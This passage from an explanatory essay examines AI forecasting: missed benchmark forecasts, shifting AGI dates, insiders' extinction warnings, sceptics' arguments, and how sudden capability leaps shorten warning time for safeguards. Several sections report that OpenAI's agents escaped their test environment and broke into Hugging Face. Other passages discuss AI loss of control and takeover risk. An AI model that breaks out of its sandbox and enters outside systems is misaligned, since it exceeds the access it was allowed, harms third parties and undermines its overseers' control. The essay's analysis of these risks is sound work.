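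One such failure doesn't prove that someone forecasts badly. A well-calibrated person who gives 10% to each of three unrelated events still has a 27% chance of seeing at least one happen. If they make 20 such forecasts and five of the events happen, bad luck becomes hard to believe, because a well-calibrated person would see five or more only about 4% of the time. The field has too few resolved forecasts for this kind of test, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and people checked. Forecasts about AI are also far from independent, so several can fail at once if a new training method works better than expected.

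The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel of experts also guessed too low. They expected a score of 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, and the result was 33%. How much progress they missed depends on how steeply the benchmark's scores rise with ability. On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use, going from 14% to 33% takes about two years of ordinary progress if the slope is 1, but about five months if it is 5.

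The result also doesn't show a break in the trend, because there was hardly any earlier trend to compare it with. When researchers introduced LiveCodeBench Pro in June 2025, every model they tested scored zero on its hard problems. Even on a measure with a long record, a forecast can fail because the forecaster extended the wrong trend. Someone who assumed in 2025 that METR's time horizon would keep doubling every seven months would have been astonished by Claude Opus 4.6, though it was only slightly above the faster trend that began in 2024. A surprising result shows a break only if it also exceeds the trend in earlier results.

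The same result can also surprise different groups in opposite directions. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of the forecasts by the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The experts thought generative AI would assist 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median answer was 10%. If the true figure is 14%, AI will have spread more slowly than the experts expected and faster than the public expected. The experts expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

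AI capabilities sometimes surprise people because they tested for them late. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of AI agents broad scientific topics without suggesting any ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced more notes, draft papers and proofs than the two researchers could review in months. The researchers checked only part of this work and found no major scientific error in that part. Some of the work came from a model that had been public for almost two months, and they concluded that models "could already do this work before we noticed".

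### Forecast dates that moved later

If AI kept beating expectations, forecasters should predict earlier dates for AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates based on capability thresholds, such as those on the forecasting website Metaculus, did fall over several years, from about 50 years away to about five. More recently, Metaculus forecasters' median date for the first general AI system moved later, from about 2031 at the end of 2024 to October 2032 in July 2026.

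A forecast can move later simply because time passes and the event hasn't happened. Suppose someone thinks an event is equally likely to happen in each of the next ten years, so their median is five years away. If a year passes without the event, nine equally likely years remain and the median moves half a year later. If they instead expect the same chance every year indefinitely, the median moves a full year later for each year without the event. Nineteen months passed between the two Metaculus readings, so time alone could account for most or all of the delay.

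The later date on Metaculus is still evidence against the popular view that the models of 2025 and 2026 convinced forecasters that progress had broken from its trend. If they had, the date should have moved earlier by enough to outweigh the passing time, and it didn't, even after Mythos Preview. Metaculus users aren't a random sample, but they follow AI closely and can change their forecasts whenever they like.

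### Warnings from inside the field

Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article says people who expected an AI catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before July 2026. They got much more attention after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%.

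Hubinger's figure is a much stronger claim than the similar median in the AI Impacts survey, because the survey's main question set no time limit and also counted a permanent loss of human power. Someone who gave AI a 3% chance of killing everyone by 2036, and a 7% chance of permanently taking power from people after that, would match the survey's median but be far less worried than Hubinger.

Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Bengio has said he was surprised, having thought AI would take decades or centuries. He now thinks it might take only a few years. That month the two also issued a joint warning with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

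On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He also wanted independent outsiders to help evaluate models. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. The Czech news article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, published by SMARTmania, reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought this was too little. He thought the companies exaggerated their need to coordinate and that each could simply stop.

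SMARTmania reports mainly on a series of interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, held with current and former staff of the three leading companies. Irving put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considered absurdly high. Palisade admits that the interviewees aren't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and it had published only 12 of its 22 interviews. Safety staff were also over-represented, and people who already fear AI have more reason to choose safety work.

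The suspicion that these warnings are marketing is more plausible for some speakers than for others. A chief executive may benefit if people think his product is immensely powerful, or if a slowdown also binds his competitors. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Coxon, however, gave up his job. People who resign over a danger are probably sincere, though their estimates may still be wrong.

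It is harder to tell how far the rest of the field agreed with them. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers preferred slower progress over the next five years, 34% faster progress and 29% the current pace. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development. The two results aren't directly comparable, because a researcher could want faster progress in general and still want the few most powerful systems held back. But support for slowing down may well have grown over those two years.

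### The sceptics' case

The best-known sceptics accept that AI has improved but dispute what the improvement will lead to. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that people confuse advances in AI methods with effects on the world. After a method improves, someone has to build useful products, and then organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign them. Hospitals, banks and power companies have even more reason to be slow, since their mistakes can do serious harm and regulators watch them.

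If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a jump on a benchmark needn't cause a jump in harm. They also argue that people can control capable systems by ordinary means such as restricting access, auditing and adding fail-safes. The break-in at Hugging Face supports their view that ordinary security matters a great deal, because the agents got out through a weakness in their test environment. But it also shows that a leading company failed to apply such security to its own experiments. Slow adoption also doesn't protect anyone from attackers, because they can use a new capability without reorganizing an institution or waiting for a regulator.

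Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence at all. He argues that they learn mainly from text and so have a poor understanding of the physical world. He has also argued that their errors build up over a long answer. If each step has a chance e of going irrecoverably wrong, the chance that all n steps succeed is:

chance of success = (1 − e)ⁿ

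If a model makes errors on 1% of steps and can't correct them, it completes 100 steps about 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. The assumption that errors can't be corrected has become less realistic, because models that write and run programs can notice a failure and try again. METR's time horizon rose from minutes to hours in about three years, which would have required extremely low error rates if models couldn't correct themselves.

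The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks do badly in situations unlike their training, and that more data and computation won't make them reliable. METR's results give some support to his view on reliability, since Opus 4.6's time horizon was far shorter at an 80% success rate than at 50%. But scores rose on ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games, and that counts against the stronger version of his claim, even on the lower of GPT-6 Astra's two scores.

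Klainerman (2026) makes the narrower objection in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that impressive recent results alone don't demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Public measurements from 2026 are consistent with this, showing faster progress than before 2024 but no clear second speed-up.

Gusev and Bernal Neira warn against treating a model's failure as a permanent limit, because it shows only what one model couldn't do on one date. Once someone has demonstrated a capability, it remains available to later models. Their argument is a good reason to distrust old lists of things AI can't do, but it doesn't show that progress will continue, and they accept that the trend could stop.

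Neither side can claim to speak for experts in general. The people who warned and the people who objected became prominent partly because they had strong opinions. The surveys are broader, but about 90% of the people AI Impacts invited didn't reply. Of those who did, 51% put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the people who didn't reply would have said the same, to about 95%, if all of them would have. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the size of the sample doesn't rule them out.

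### Whether suddenness matters for safety

The usual reason for fearing a sudden leap is that it leaves no time to prepare. If progress is steady, and some warning sign appears before AI becomes dangerous, then:

warning time = (dangerous level − warning level) / rate of progress

Take the pace of about 14 ECI points a year, and suppose that a warning sign appears 7 points before the danger. People have six months to respond. A leap worth five months of progress, about the size of Mythos Preview's lead over Anthropic's own trend, would leave one month. Whether this matters depends on how long the safeguard takes to build:

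| Time the safeguard takes | Steady progress, six months' warning | After a leap, one month's warning |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | Ready in time | Ready in time |
| Three months | Ready in time | Too late |
| Eighteen months | Too late | Too late |

The leap changes the outcome only for the safeguard that takes three months. A software company might repair a known flaw in two weeks, but new laws and international agreements usually take longer than eighteen months. Even at the ordinary fast pace of progress, developers have replaced a model by the time such a slow safeguard designed for it comes into force. Gusev and Bernal Neira make this point about universities and journals, which change over years while models improve over months.

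Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

gap = AI capability − capacity for control

If capability grows faster than control, the gap between them widens, even if both grow smoothly. Nobody has a common scale for the two, so the size of the gap can't be calculated. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that a widening gap doesn't prove control has failed, because existing safeguards may still be sufficient. People could also lose influence without any dramatic event, by handing over decisions until they can't realistically take them back.

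People who expect gradual change can still be alarmed. Paul Christiano defended the gradual view in 2018, and *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him in September 2026 as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

There is still a good argument that leaps are worse than steady progress, which lets developers make their mistakes on weaker systems and learn from them. A leap may carry a system past the range in which anyone has tested the safeguards, which was Yudkowsky's main concern. The break-in at Hugging Face was unpleasant, but developers can learn from it because the agents exposed weak security without being capable enough to cause a disaster. That helps only if companies fix what went wrong before they build much stronger systems.

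The simulated network attack illustrates both arguments. Opus 4.6 completed well over half of the steps in its best attempt. It was released about two months before Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could complete them all, so anyone counting steps had some warning. Anthropic then gave software companies about two more months by restricting access to Mythos Preview. A developer can gain time this way whether a model's abilities emerged suddenly or gradually. But restricting access doesn't help with accidents inside the company, such as when agents running in OpenAI's own tests broke into Hugging Face.

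Forecasters have started to estimate how much of the danger from AI comes from the speed of its progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of its panel in May and June 2026 on harms such as deaths caused by AI and losses from cybercrime. For many questions, forecasters gave separate answers for different rates of AI progress. In a hypothetical case where they put the chance of a disaster at 3% with rapid progress and 1% with slow progress, rapid progress would be associated with an extra 2 percentage points of risk. The institute says this comparison only partly isolates the effect of speed. A world with rapid progress might also have fiercer competition between companies, which could cause harm by itself.

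Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which measurements should prompt action, for example when AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. A government that has already agreed on its response could act in three months instead of eighteen, which could be soon enough if progress is steady. If a jump is large enough, however, the danger would arrive at the same time as the warning, and only safeguards already in place would help. Sarma and colleagues therefore also want monitoring that can detect discontinuities, and they consider annual assessments too slow if AI transforms society before 2030.
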